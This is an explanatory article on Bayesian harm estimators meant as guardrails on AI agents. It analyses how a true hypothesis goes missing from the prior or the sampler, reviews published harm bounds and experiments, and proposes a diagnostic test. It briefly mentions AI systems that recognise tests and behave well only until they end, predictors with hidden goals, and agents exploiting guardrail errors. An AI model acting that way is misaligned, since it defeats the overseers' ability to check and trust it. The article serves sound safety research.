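# Hypotheses missing from the prior and hypotheses missed by the sampler in Bayesian harm estimation

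## What a Bayesian harm estimator computes and where a hypothesis can go missing

A Bayesian harm estimator calculates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm when nobody knows for certain how the relevant part of the world works. It weights many competing explanations of past observations by their initial plausibility and their fit to those observations, then takes the weighted average of the harm they predict. Some versions instead use the worst prediction among the plausible explanations. The result would go to a guardrail, a check that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the theorem that determines how the weights change as observations arrive.

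A Bayesian harm estimator can assign a low harm probability to a dangerous action for two reasons. Its designers may have given the true explanation a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. Or the true explanation may have substantial posterior probability, but the neural network that generates explanations never produces it.

### The proposal behind the question

The question arose in AI safety from the work of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued that the leading companies' pursuit of AI agents, systems that plan and act toward goals on their own, could end in an irreversible loss of human control. As an alternative they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories that account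 for the observations, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. They want it to be a tool for scientists and for research on safer AI. They also want it to be a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway, and in that role it is a harm estimator.

Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* for estimating harm at run time, one action at a time, because tests before release are spot checks. Deployment conditions may differ from test conditions, and a capable system may recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

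Averaging over explanations guards against overconfidence. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and only one of them implies that an action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 proposal that nothing in ordinary training methods makes a network keep both, and a network that keeps only the harmless one will predict with full confidence that the action is safe. Averaging the two with equal weight keeps half the predicted harm in the estimate.

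LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit, is still developing the system. In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

### From prior to harm probability

In this setting, a hypothesis is a complete candidate explanation of the data, meaning that it assigns a probability to any possible observation and to harm for any action under consideration. Bengio and colleagues usually call this a "theory".

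In an invented example, an AI agent runs a chemical reactor and proposes to raise the operating temperature. The records cover twenty earlier runs, all at lower temperatures and all without accident, though a few show small pressure spikes. One hypothesis is that the reaction is stable. Another is that the cooling pump is ageing. The third is that a contaminant in the feedstock causes the spikes and will set off a runaway reaction at the higher temperature.

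Each hypothesis begins with a *prior*, the weight it has before anyone looks at the data; the priors of all hypotheses sum to one. The *likelihood* is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data actually observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they again sum to one. The outcome is the *posterior*, the weight of the hypothesis after the data. With $h$ for a hypothesis and $D$ for the data,

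$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}.$$

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Harm probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable reaction | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Ageing pump | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Contaminant | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The contaminant hypothesis starts as an outsider, but it explains the spikes six times as well as its rivals and rises to 0.24. The harm probability of an action $a$ is then the posterior average

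$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h),$$

which here comes to 0.56 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.90, or about 0.23. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 rejects the action. A system that had kept only the most probable hypothesis would have put the harm at 0.01 and let the agent proceed.

The prior is a design choice. In a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggested writing hypotheses as computer programs and halving the prior with every extra bit of description length, so that simpler explanations start with higher probability. Whether to average the hypotheses' predictions is also a design choice. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody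 knows which one. A vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The paper's harm bounds build on the idea of deferring to the most pessimistic member, which cannot underestimate the harm but causes a good deal of needless caution.

### Why the sum is out of reach, and what a sampler does instead

The denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over all hypotheses, which is easy to compute when there are only three. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues ran an experiment on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, whose payouts depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. A computer can sum over all 1,024 possible strings exactly. But each further digit doubles the number, and a string of 300 digits would allow about 10<sup>90</sup> hypotheses, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the hypotheses are programs of unrestricted length, there are infinitely many.

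A single likelihood can also take a lot of computation, because a hypothesis rarely includes everything that affects the data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn in the 2025 proposal. It is easy to state the probability that rain wets the grass, but the probability that it has rained, given wet grass, depends on snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other unmentioned cause, and the calculation has to sum over all their combinations.

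The standard way around a sum of this kind is to draw a manageable number of hypotheses at random, in proportion to their posterior weight, and to average over the draws. With $K$ draws $h_1, \dots, h_K$ the estimate becomes

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{harm} \mid a, h_k).$$

Older methods, most notably Markov chain Monte Carlo, produce the draws by moving step by step from one hypothesis to another. They can be slow, and they have trouble crossing between separate clusters of good hypotheses. An *amortized sampler* is a neural network that learns, in one long and compute-intensive training phase, to generate hypotheses roughly in proportion to the posterior. After training, each draw takes little computation. The term "amortized" comes from accounting and is used here because the computation spent on training is spread over all the later questions.

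The amortized sampler has no set of hypotheses drawn from the posterior to learn from, as an image generator has real images, because producing such hypotheses is the problem it has to solve. Its designers can, however, score any given hypothesis by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, which gives the height only of the spot where the person is standing. Experience with other mountains may suggest where to look next, but the person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot on the map.

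### One hypothesis on its way to the estimate

Suppose that the contaminant is real. Before it can affect the guardrail's decision, the hypothesis that describes it has to get through several steps.

The hypothesis must first be expressible. If the designers describe the reactor only by temperature, pressure and flow, no combination of values for those variables can represent "there is a contaminant". The hypothesis also needs a prior above zero. The designers might include a variable for feedstock composition but restrict it to the substances on the supplier's list, which gives any other substance a prior of zero. The hypotheses with positive prior weight form the *model class*, and exclusion from it is the first place where a hypothesis can go missing. Because zero times any likelihood is zero, an excluded hypothesis has a posterior of zero however many runs are observed.

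A hypothesis with a tiny prior, unlike one with a prior of zero, can still become the most probable if enough data favour it. This holds even for a hypothesis 40 bits longer than its rival, which starts at roughly a trillionth of the rival's weight under a prior that halves with every bit.

Next the hypothesis must fit the data, and one that fits badly should lose weight. In a large system, however, the likelihood is itself an approximation. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect that theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out will tend to receive too low a likelihood. Such theories often concentrate their probability on a few configurations of the data, which a network with limited computing power may fail to find. The proposal's example is quantum physics, which for large molecules would receive less weight than rougher chemical theories that are easier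 to compute with. The approximation could likewise take weight from a true hypothesis that would have kept it under the exact rule.

The sampler must then generate the hypothesis, and this is the second point at which it can go missing. An accurate sampler would produce the contaminant hypothesis in about 24 of every 100 draws. If the hypothesis never came up in training, the network may give it a probability of one in a million, and the chance that it appears in a thousand draws is then about 0.1 percent. Even if it appeared once, it would add less than 0.001 to the harm estimate. A *mode* is a region of high posterior weight, and a *missed mode* is one that the sampler has a negligible probability of generating in any realistic number of draws.

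In his February 2024 blog post, Bengio distinguishes missed modes from two milder faults: slightly wrong weights on the right hypotheses, and *spurious modes*, which are bad hypotheses that the network treats as plausible. Spurious modes mostly make the guardrail too cautious, whereas a missed mode can make it confidently wrong about harm. Drawing more samples from the same network will not normally reveal a missed mode, because the network rarely samples the hypotheses in it.

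The hypothesis enters the harm estimate only after all these steps. It contributes its share of the draws multiplied by its harm probability of 0.90.

### Model error and inference error

In the reactor case, the contaminant hypothesis can be missing from either the prior or the sampler's draws. If the prior leaves it out, Bayes' rule divides all the weight between the stable reaction and the ageing pump, about 0.74 to 0.26, and the average harm falls to 0.02. If the prior includes it but an otherwise perfect sampler never generates it, the draws are split between the same two hypotheses in the same proportion. The estimate is again 0.02, and the guardrail accepts the action.

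The difference lies in the harm probability under the *target posterior*, which the guardrail never displays. The target posterior is the exact result of Bayes' rule for the chosen prior and data, and the sampler is meant to reproduce it. *Model error* is the gap between the true harm probability and the target posterior's harm probability. *Inference error* is the gap between the target posterior's harm probability and the sampler's estimate.

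| | Contaminant outside the prior | Contaminant never sampled |
|---|---|---|
| True harm probability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Under the target posterior | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Delivered by the sampler | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model error | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Inference error | 0 | 0.21 |

The 0.67 in the right-hand column arises even though the true hypothesis is in the model class, because twenty runs are too few to raise it above its rivals. Model error can therefore come from scarce data or a lopsided prior as well as from a missing hypothesis.

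In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the current version of the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues distinguish the same three levels: the true distribution $P^*$, the posterior $P_n$ after $n$ observations, and the trained network $Q$, which now works with statements in natural language. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification (no hypothesis in the model class is the process that generated the data), insufficient data or a bad prior, and that limited computing power keeps $Q$ from matching the posterior. Their safety case concerns predictors that acquire hidden goals. Both this paper and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) state that it does not cover one-off honest mistakes, but one such mistake is enough to let the reactor overheat.

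How fast data can reduce model error depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the data. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. In plain words, it is the average amount of evidence that one observation provides for the true hypothesis over a rival, when the observations really do come from the true one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h^* \,\|\, h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim h^*}\!\left[\log \frac{P(z \mid h^*)}{P(z \mid h)}\right].$$

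Here $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, $h$ the rival and $z$ a single observation. The divergence is zero when the two hypotheses assign the same probability to every observation, and positive otherwise. In the reactor case, the twenty runs multiplied the odds of "contaminant" against "stable reaction" by six. Dividing the natural logarithm of six, about 1.8, by twenty gives a rough estimate of the divergence, 0.09 per run. At that rate, another fifty runs would multiply the odds by a further factor of nearly ninety, and the target posterior would concentrate on the contaminant.

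If the contaminant hypothesis is outside the model class, all the posterior weight goes to other hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the posterior then concentrates on the members of the class with the smallest divergence from the truth. Such a *KL-closest* hypothesis may predict the data very well but harm poorly, because the divergence reflects only the kind of observation in the record. All the reactor's runs took place at lower temperatures. More of them would concentrate the posterior further on either a stable reaction or an ageing pump, and the estimate would stay between 0.01 and 0.05 for an action whose true harm probability is 0.90.

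## What the published harm bounds assume about the prior and the sampler

A theorem that capped the true harm probability would rule out cases like the reactor's, where the estimate stays below 0.05 while the true probability is 0.90. Bengio and colleagues prove two such theorems in their paper on Bayesian oracles (2024, final version 2025). Under certain conditions, each theorem bounds the harm probability according to the true hypothesis by a number that one can calculate without knowing which hypothesis is true.

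A harm bound's guarantee depends on conditions that can be found by following its proof. If the prior leaves out the true hypothesis, any step that needs posterior weight on that hypothesis fails. Steps that need exact posterior weights also fail when the guardrail gets its weights from a sampler that missed a mode.

### The bound for independent data

The simpler bound, Proposition 3.3, applies to observations that come independently from one fixed source. It develops Bengio's proposal in the February 2024 blog post to search for a hypothesis that is plausible and also predicts harm. The cautious hypothesis $\tilde h$ is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability for the action, and its harm probability is the bound. In the reactor example, the products are 0.006 for the stable reaction, 0.010 for the ageing pump and 0.216 for the contaminant, so the bound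 is the contaminant's harm probability, 0.90.

The proof needs the true hypothesis $h^*$ to have overtaken every rival. According to Proposition 3.1, this happens with probability one if the data keep coming, and the posterior weight of $h^*$ then tends to one. Once $h^*$ leads,

$$P(h^* \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tilde h) \;\ge\; P(\tilde h \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tilde h) \;\ge\; P(h^* \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h^*).$$

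The first inequality holds because $h^*$ has the largest posterior weight, and the second because $\tilde h$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(h^* \mid D)$, which must be above zero, gives the bound. Both inequalities use exact posterior weights. If a sampler has missed the contaminant, the largest product it can find is the pump's, and the guardrail uses 0.05 as if it were a bound.

Proposition 3.1 rests on a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob. Doob showed that if the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability one. As Miller (2018) explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, convergence can still fail on a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero, and one cannot tell whether a particular hypothesis belongs to that set. If the designers put all the prior weight on a single wrong hypothesis, Doob's theorem still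 holds, but the posterior never reaches the truth.

Bengio and colleagues exclude these exceptions with two conditions. The model class must be countable, meaning that one could number its hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true hypothesis must have a prior above zero. The exceptions have a total prior of zero, so the true hypothesis cannot be among them. This argument fails for an uncountable class. Suppose the pump's failure rate can be any real number between 0 and 1, and the prior spreads smoothly over that range. Each exact value, including the true one, then has a prior of zero. Other theorems cover many such cases, but they show only that the posterior gathers around the true value, and they need extra assumptions such as smoothness.

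Proposition 3.1 also assumes that no two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the observations. "The reaction is stable at every temperature" and "the reaction is stable up to the old limit and runs away above it" assign the same probabilities to the results of every low-temperature run, so no number of such runs can distinguish them. This assumption matters for harm because the dangerous action is often one that nobody has tried, which makes such pairs hard to avoid.

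Finally, the bound is guaranteed only after some number of observations, which the proposition does not give. In the reactor case, the log-odds of the contaminant against the stable reaction rise by about 0.09 per run, so the contaminant should become the most probable hypothesis after roughly ten more runs. But this calculation assumes that the contaminant is real. Until the true hypothesis is the most probable, the bound may hold, as it does here, or fail. It would have failed with no runs on record and a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.05 on the contaminant, because the contaminant's product would have been 0.009, less than the pump's 0.0125, and the bound would have been 0.05.

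### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent. Proposition 4.5 drops the independence assumption and also allows hypotheses that predict the same observations. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the next observation $z$ given the whole record so far, $D_t$. The posterior need not converge on the truth under these weaker conditions, but the proof shows that the true hypothesis's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight.

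The argument follows the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, $W_t = 1/P(h^* \mid D_t)$. If the data really come from $h^*$, the expected value of $W$ after the next observation is

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h^*, D_t)\,\frac{\sum_h P(h \mid D_t)\,P(z \mid h, D_t)}{P(h^* \mid D_t)\,P(z \mid h^*, D_t)} \;\le\; W_t,$$

where the outer sum runs over the observations that $h^*$ considers possible. The fraction is Bayes' rule turned upside down. The factor $P(z \mid h^*, D_t)$ cancels, and the numerators add up to at most one, which leaves $1/P(h^* \mid D_t)$. A quantity like $W$, whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, is a *supermartingale*. The cancellation depends on exact Bayesian updating, and a neural network's approximate weights would not in general have this property.

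By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the share had more than a 10 percent chance of rising tenfold, one could make money on average by buying it and selling if it did. Applying the inequality to $W$ gives Proposition 4.2, which states that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta P(h^*)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If a real contaminant has a prior of 0.05, its posterior weight therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of staying at or above 0.0025 for as long as the reactor runs.

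The remaining risk can be permanent. The paper constructs a case in which the true hypothesis assigns the first observation a probability of only $\delta$, a rival hypothesis assigns it a probability of one, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true hypothesis loses most of its weight, and no later data can restore it.

To turn this result into a harm bound, one ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the $n$-th one if

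$$P(h_n \mid D_t) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(h_m \mid D_t).$$

A hypothesis is in the *credible set* if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability in the set. In the reactor example, the stable reaction has a fraction of 1, the contaminant 0.30 and the pump 0.20. An $\alpha$ of 0.25 keeps the stable reaction and the contaminant, which gives a bound of 0.90. An $\alpha$ of 0.4 keeps only the stable reaction, which gives a bound of 0.01.

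Proposition 4.5 therefore requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\delta P(h^*)$. Any hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the credible set, because the sum on the right never exceeds one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta P(h^*)$. The true hypothesis then stays in the set, and the maximum harm probability over the set is at least as high as the true one, for all times and all actions at once. For 95 percent confidence in the reactor case, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0025.

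Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed the credible set in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a system that copies a human demonstrator and asks for help when the credible hypotheses disagree. They recommend an $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, but acknowledge that the programmers probably don't know this weight and will have to estimate it. Once $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are fixed, the guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis has a prior above $\alpha/\delta$. The true hypothesis can therefore be in the model class but have too low a prior for the guarantee to apply, which is a serious problem for priors that spread their weight over many hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. The guardrail can still compute its maximum, but the theorem no longer connects that number to the true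 harm.

A small $\alpha$ also makes sampling harder. With $\alpha$ at 0.0025, even a perfect sampler may return a hypothesis at the edge of the credible set only once in 400 draws, yet that hypothesis counts as much toward the maximum as the leading one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They leave open how to correct for a learned estimator's errors, including those that an agent might learn to exploit.

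### What remains of the bound when the truth is absent

When the true hypothesis is outside the model class, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses in the class that are closest to it in KL divergence. Bengio and colleagues (2024) remark that a modified form of Proposition 3.1 still holds in this case, with one of these closest hypotheses eventually having the largest weight.

The proof of Proposition 3.3 still works if one of these hypotheses takes the place of $h^*$. Let $h_0$ be the KL-closest hypothesis that currently leads. The same two inequalities give

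$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, h_0) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tilde h).$$

The bound is then no longer guaranteed to cover the true harm probability. In the reactor case without the contaminant hypothesis, $h_0$ is either the stable reaction or the ageing pump, and neither describes the actual reactor. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the bound is at least as high as the harm probability under $h_0$, which is 0.01 or 0.05.

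The posterior may not even settle on one wrong hypothesis. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and a prior that divides its weight equally between two biased coins, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails to the same degree. Because both are equally far from the truth, each toss moves the logarithm of their posterior odds up or down by the same amount, as in a random walk. Nearly all the weight will therefore keep shifting from one coin to the other, without end. If the two hypotheses gave different probabilities of harm, the average harm estimate would keep swinging between them however much data came in.

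### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues used the slot machine with ten arms, which they call an "exploding bandit", to test guardrails based on their bounds. Each arm has ten binary features that the agent can see. The hidden string determines which features pay, and each payout is the number of paying features the arm has, plus random noise. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best arm's average payout, so seeking higher payouts brings the agent closer to an explosion. The researchers had in mind situations where profit conflicts with safety.

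An episode lasted at most 25 steps. The agent chose arms at random, favoring those it expected to give high rewards, and the guardrail removed any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a threshold. If the guardrail removed all ten arms, the episode ended. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

| Guardrail | Harm probability it uses | Outcome |
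|---|---|---|
| Cheating | That of the true hidden string | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all strings | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail at higher ones |
| Proposition 3.3 | That of the cautious hypothesis | About as conservative as Proposition 4.5 with a low $\alpha$ |
| Proposition 4.5 | The highest in the credible set | Strongly dependent on $\alpha$ |

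Even the cheating guardrail, which uses the true probabilities, let many agents die at a threshold of 0.1. Limiting the risk of each action only weakly limits the risk over a whole episode, because twenty-five actions that each carry a 10 percent risk of an explosion together carry a 93 percent risk.

When $\alpha$ is close to one, the credible set shrinks toward the single most probable string. The guardrail then rejected few actions, and deaths were frequent. Reward rose as $\alpha$ increased, but at a threshold of 0.1 it eventually fell because so many agents died early. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and reward were both low. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse. On this evidence, the worst-case rule had no clear practical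 advantage over averaging.

The theorem also requires a very low $\alpha$ in this case. All 1,024 strings start with equal weight, so 95 percent confidence needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 1/1,024. A system can still function with a tiny $\alpha$. In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues gave their imitation learner about half a million candidate models of a travel agent and an $\alpha$ of 10<sup>−14</sup>. It asked for help in only about 487 of 32,768 time steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the imitation learner gets new data each time it asks for help, whereas the bandit's episode ends when the guardrail has rejected every arm.

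In a separate test without rejections or deaths, Bengio and colleagues measured coverage, which is how often the estimate from the credible set was at least as high as the true harm probability. At larger values of $\alpha$, coverage was much higher than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The high overall coverage came from less dangerous actions. Anyone assessing a harm estimator should therefore check its coverage on dangerous actions separately.

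The experiment tested neither a prior that omits the true hypothesis nor a sampler that misses it. The hidden string was always one of the 1,024 in the model class, and the computer calculated every posterior weight exactly. The deaths must have had other causes, such as a lenient threshold or too few observations. Removing the true string from the class would have tested the first failure, and replacing the exact calculation with a trained sampler would have tested the second.

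### The true distribution, the posterior and the predictor

The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* covers imperfect networks. It distinguishes three levels: the true distribution $P^*$, the posterior $P_n$, and the trained predictor $Q$. $P^*$ governs both what happens in the world and which facts enter the dataset. $Q$ outputs a probability for each query and keeps no memory between queries. Model error is the difference between $P^*$ and $P_n$, and inference error is the difference between $P_n$ and $Q$.

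The theorems about $Q$ compare it with $P_n$. One concerns overconfidence, as when $Q$ gives a harm a probability below 0.5 percent and $P_n$ gives it one above 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, as training continues, such cases become vanishingly rare among the queries that arise in deployment. The proof is short because it assumes most of what one would want to know, namely that $Q$ converges to $P_n$ on those queries. They add that any predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries. A missed mode could easily go unnoticed on such queries, since the contaminant may matter for only one query in a million.

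The main safety theorem concerns what training might produce before $Q$ reaches $P_n$. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering at all. The theorem sorts predictors into bands of similar training loss and states that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

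$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how far training can multiply that share. If such a limit exists, the rest of the proof is just a sum over the bands. The bound's usefulness depends on the size of the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither is directly computable in practice.

They expect the product to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors, which training does not reward. Their example is a chatbot that can cause severe harm only if its guardrail errs on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem itself does not assume independence, and a missed mode makes the errors correlated. A predictor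 that never considers the contaminant will underestimate the harm in every query that depends on it. These errors have a common cause, so they can occur together without a hidden goal to coordinate them.

The theorem also measures danger under $P_n$. If the posterior excludes the contaminant, an explosion it causes does not count toward a predictor's danger. Bengio and colleagues say this choice turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem, in which $Q$ only has to match $P_n$. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether $P_n$ accounts for the relevant hazards.

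The safety case also requires *guardrail adequacy*, the assumption that a system using the exact posterior $P_n$ behind the same guardrail would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$ over its whole deployment. A limit on each answer does not guarantee this, because many small increases in risk can add up, as they did in the bandit experiment. Designers have to check or assume adequacy for each kind of harm and each deployment. If it holds and $Q$ converges to $P_n$, the deployed system becomes as safe as the one using $P_n$ in the limit of unlimited computing power.

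But adequacy, too, depends on harm probabilities under $P_n$. Suppose that leaving the reactor's temperature alone carries a harm probability of 0.01. With the contaminant outside the prior, $P_n$ gives the higher temperature a harm probability of 0.02, an increase of 0.7 in log-odds. The true increase, from 0.01 to 0.90, is 6.8. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ were 1 and this were the only decision, the posterior would count as adequate and the reactor would very probably overheat. The paper requires the model class to contain a correct causal model, but with a finite dataset that model may still have too little weight to affect the decision.

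## Telling the two failures apart, and why better sampling cannot repair the prior

The reactor's guardrail received the same harm estimate, 0.02, whether the prior omitted the contaminant or the sampler missed it. An engineer who sees only that number cannot tell whether to repair the prior or the sampler. One more calculation can usually show which failure occurred, if someone can name the hypothesis that might be missing.

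### One estimate from two different faults

Suppose an AI agent runs a regional power grid and proposes to switch off a transmission line for maintenance, which could cause a blackout. The logs contain a few brief, unexplained voltage dips. The other lines may have plenty of spare capacity, and the dips may mean nothing. A neighbouring line might instead be close to its limit, or a protective relay on that neighbouring line might have the wrong setting and disconnect it as soon as the load rises. In this invented example, the relay does have the wrong setting.

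| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Weak neighbour | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Faulty relay | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 60% |

The likelihoods are relative because only their ratios affect the posterior. The exact harm estimate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 60%, or 18.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold keeps the line on.

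If the sampler never generates the faulty relay, its draws split between the other two hypotheses 0.60 to 0.24, or about 71 to 29, and the estimate falls to 1.3%. The guardrail then lets the agent switch off the line. Training can easily produce a sampler like this. GFlowNets are a family of amortized samplers that build each hypothesis step by step, and according to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), they quickly concentrate on the modes that are easiest to reach. The steps leading to other modes then come up so rarely that training hardly adjusts their probabilities, which reinforces the imbalance.

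Suppose instead that the sampler is perfect but the designers left relay settings out of the model. The priors of the two remaining hypotheses rescale to 0.67 and 0.33, and the posterior is again 71 to 29. The harm estimate is still 1.3%, so the guardrail again accepts an action that has a 60% chance of causing a blackout.

The sampler's own statistics don't distinguish the two failures either. A common health check gives each draw an *importance weight*, its prior times likelihood divided by the probability that the sampler generates it. Uneven weights lower the *effective sample size*, which is at most 1 as a fraction of the draws. In the missed-mode case, the weights are 0.60/0.714 for spare capacity and 0.24/0.286 for the weak neighbour. Both are 0.84, so the effective sample size is 1, as it is in the omitted-prior case. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler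 that reproduced one of eight clusters exactly and left out the rest. Its effective sample size was about 0.99, although it missed 87% of the target. Trained networks that had found two of the eight clusters scored between 0.91 and 0.97.

### The membership test

The *membership test* is to write down the suspected hypothesis by hand, in the form the estimator uses, and compute its prior times its likelihood. If the faulty relay is a missed mode, it scores 0.36, against 0.84 for all other hypotheses combined, so it should appear in 30% of the draws. An accurate sampler would miss it in all twenty draws less than once in a thousand runs. If the prior excludes the faulty relay, the score is zero. The hypothesis is also missing from the prior if the estimator has no variable for relay settings, in which case nobody can write it down.

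Any sensible prior assigns zero probability to many absurd hypotheses, but a zero is worrying when the hypothesis's likelihood, computed separately, is high. The voltage dips are 3.6 times as likely under the faulty relay hypothesis as under the best hypothesis in the model class, which is a good reason to add it.

The score can also be positive but tiny. With a prior of 0.0001, the relay would score 0.00036, and an accurate sampler would generate it about four times in 10,000 draws. A short run could therefore miss it even if the sampler were working correctly. Collecting more data or re-examining the prior might help.

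In a large model class nobody can add up all the scores, but comparing two of them is enough to check the sampler. An accurate sampler draws hypotheses in proportion to their scores, so it should draw the faulty relay six times for every ten draws of spare capacity. If it draws spare capacity thousands of times and never draws the relay, it has missed the relay hypothesis.

Machine-learning engineers have long used a similar test, which Ng (2022) calls the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. His example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The recogniser has a scoring function for sentences and searches for the sentence with the highest score. The engineer compares the score of the correct sentence with that of the output. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search failed to find it; otherwise the scoring is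 wrong. Repeating this for many errors shows whether to work on the search or the scoring. If the scoring causes 95% of the errors, even a perfect search would remove only about 5%.

For a harm estimator, Ng's comparison should be changed to compare a hypothesis's share of the total score with its share of the draws. The faulty relay scores 0.36 and spare capacity 0.60, so the original rule would attribute the error entirely to the scoring. That would be right if the estimator used only the best hypothesis, but it averages over hypotheses and so needs each one in its proper proportion.

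The remedies worth trying depend on the diagnosis. Ng's lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning* describe eight possible fixes for a spam filter that performs badly. Running the training algorithm for longer repairs only a failure to optimise, whereas switching to another type of classifier repairs a badly chosen objective. Trying fixes without a diagnosis is slow and, in Ng's view, largely a matter of luck.

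Continuous parameters, such as the current at which the relay trips, are one of several things that can spoil the test in practice. The score of one exact setting gives the height of the posterior at that point but not the width of the peak. Xu estimates the width from the curvature at the top and then counts how many draws fall in the region. An earlier version of the method used only the sampler's density at the peak and wrongly reported some modes as missing.

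The membership test is also harder to interpret when the scorer is learned. In the 2026 version of the Scientist AI, the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the predictor $Q$ estimates their probability. An engineer could bypass the Explainer and give $Q$ the statement "the relay has the wrong setting". But Bengio and colleagues train $Q$ to approximate the posterior, so a low probability could result from the prior, the data or poor training. The test gives a clear result only if the engineer can compute the prior and the likelihood without relying on $Q$.

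### Why more sampling leaves the model error unchanged

Write $H^*$ for the true harm probability, $H_P$ for the target posterior's and $H_Q$ for the sampler's, averaged over unlimited draws. The model error and the inference error then add up to the total:

$$H^* - H_Q = \underbrace{(H^* - H_P)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(H_P - H_Q)}_{\text{inference error}}.$$

| | Relay never sampled | Relay outside the prior |
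|---|---|---|
| Model error | 41.1 points | 58.7 points |
| Inference error | 17.6 points | 0 |
| Total | 58.7 points | 58.7 points |

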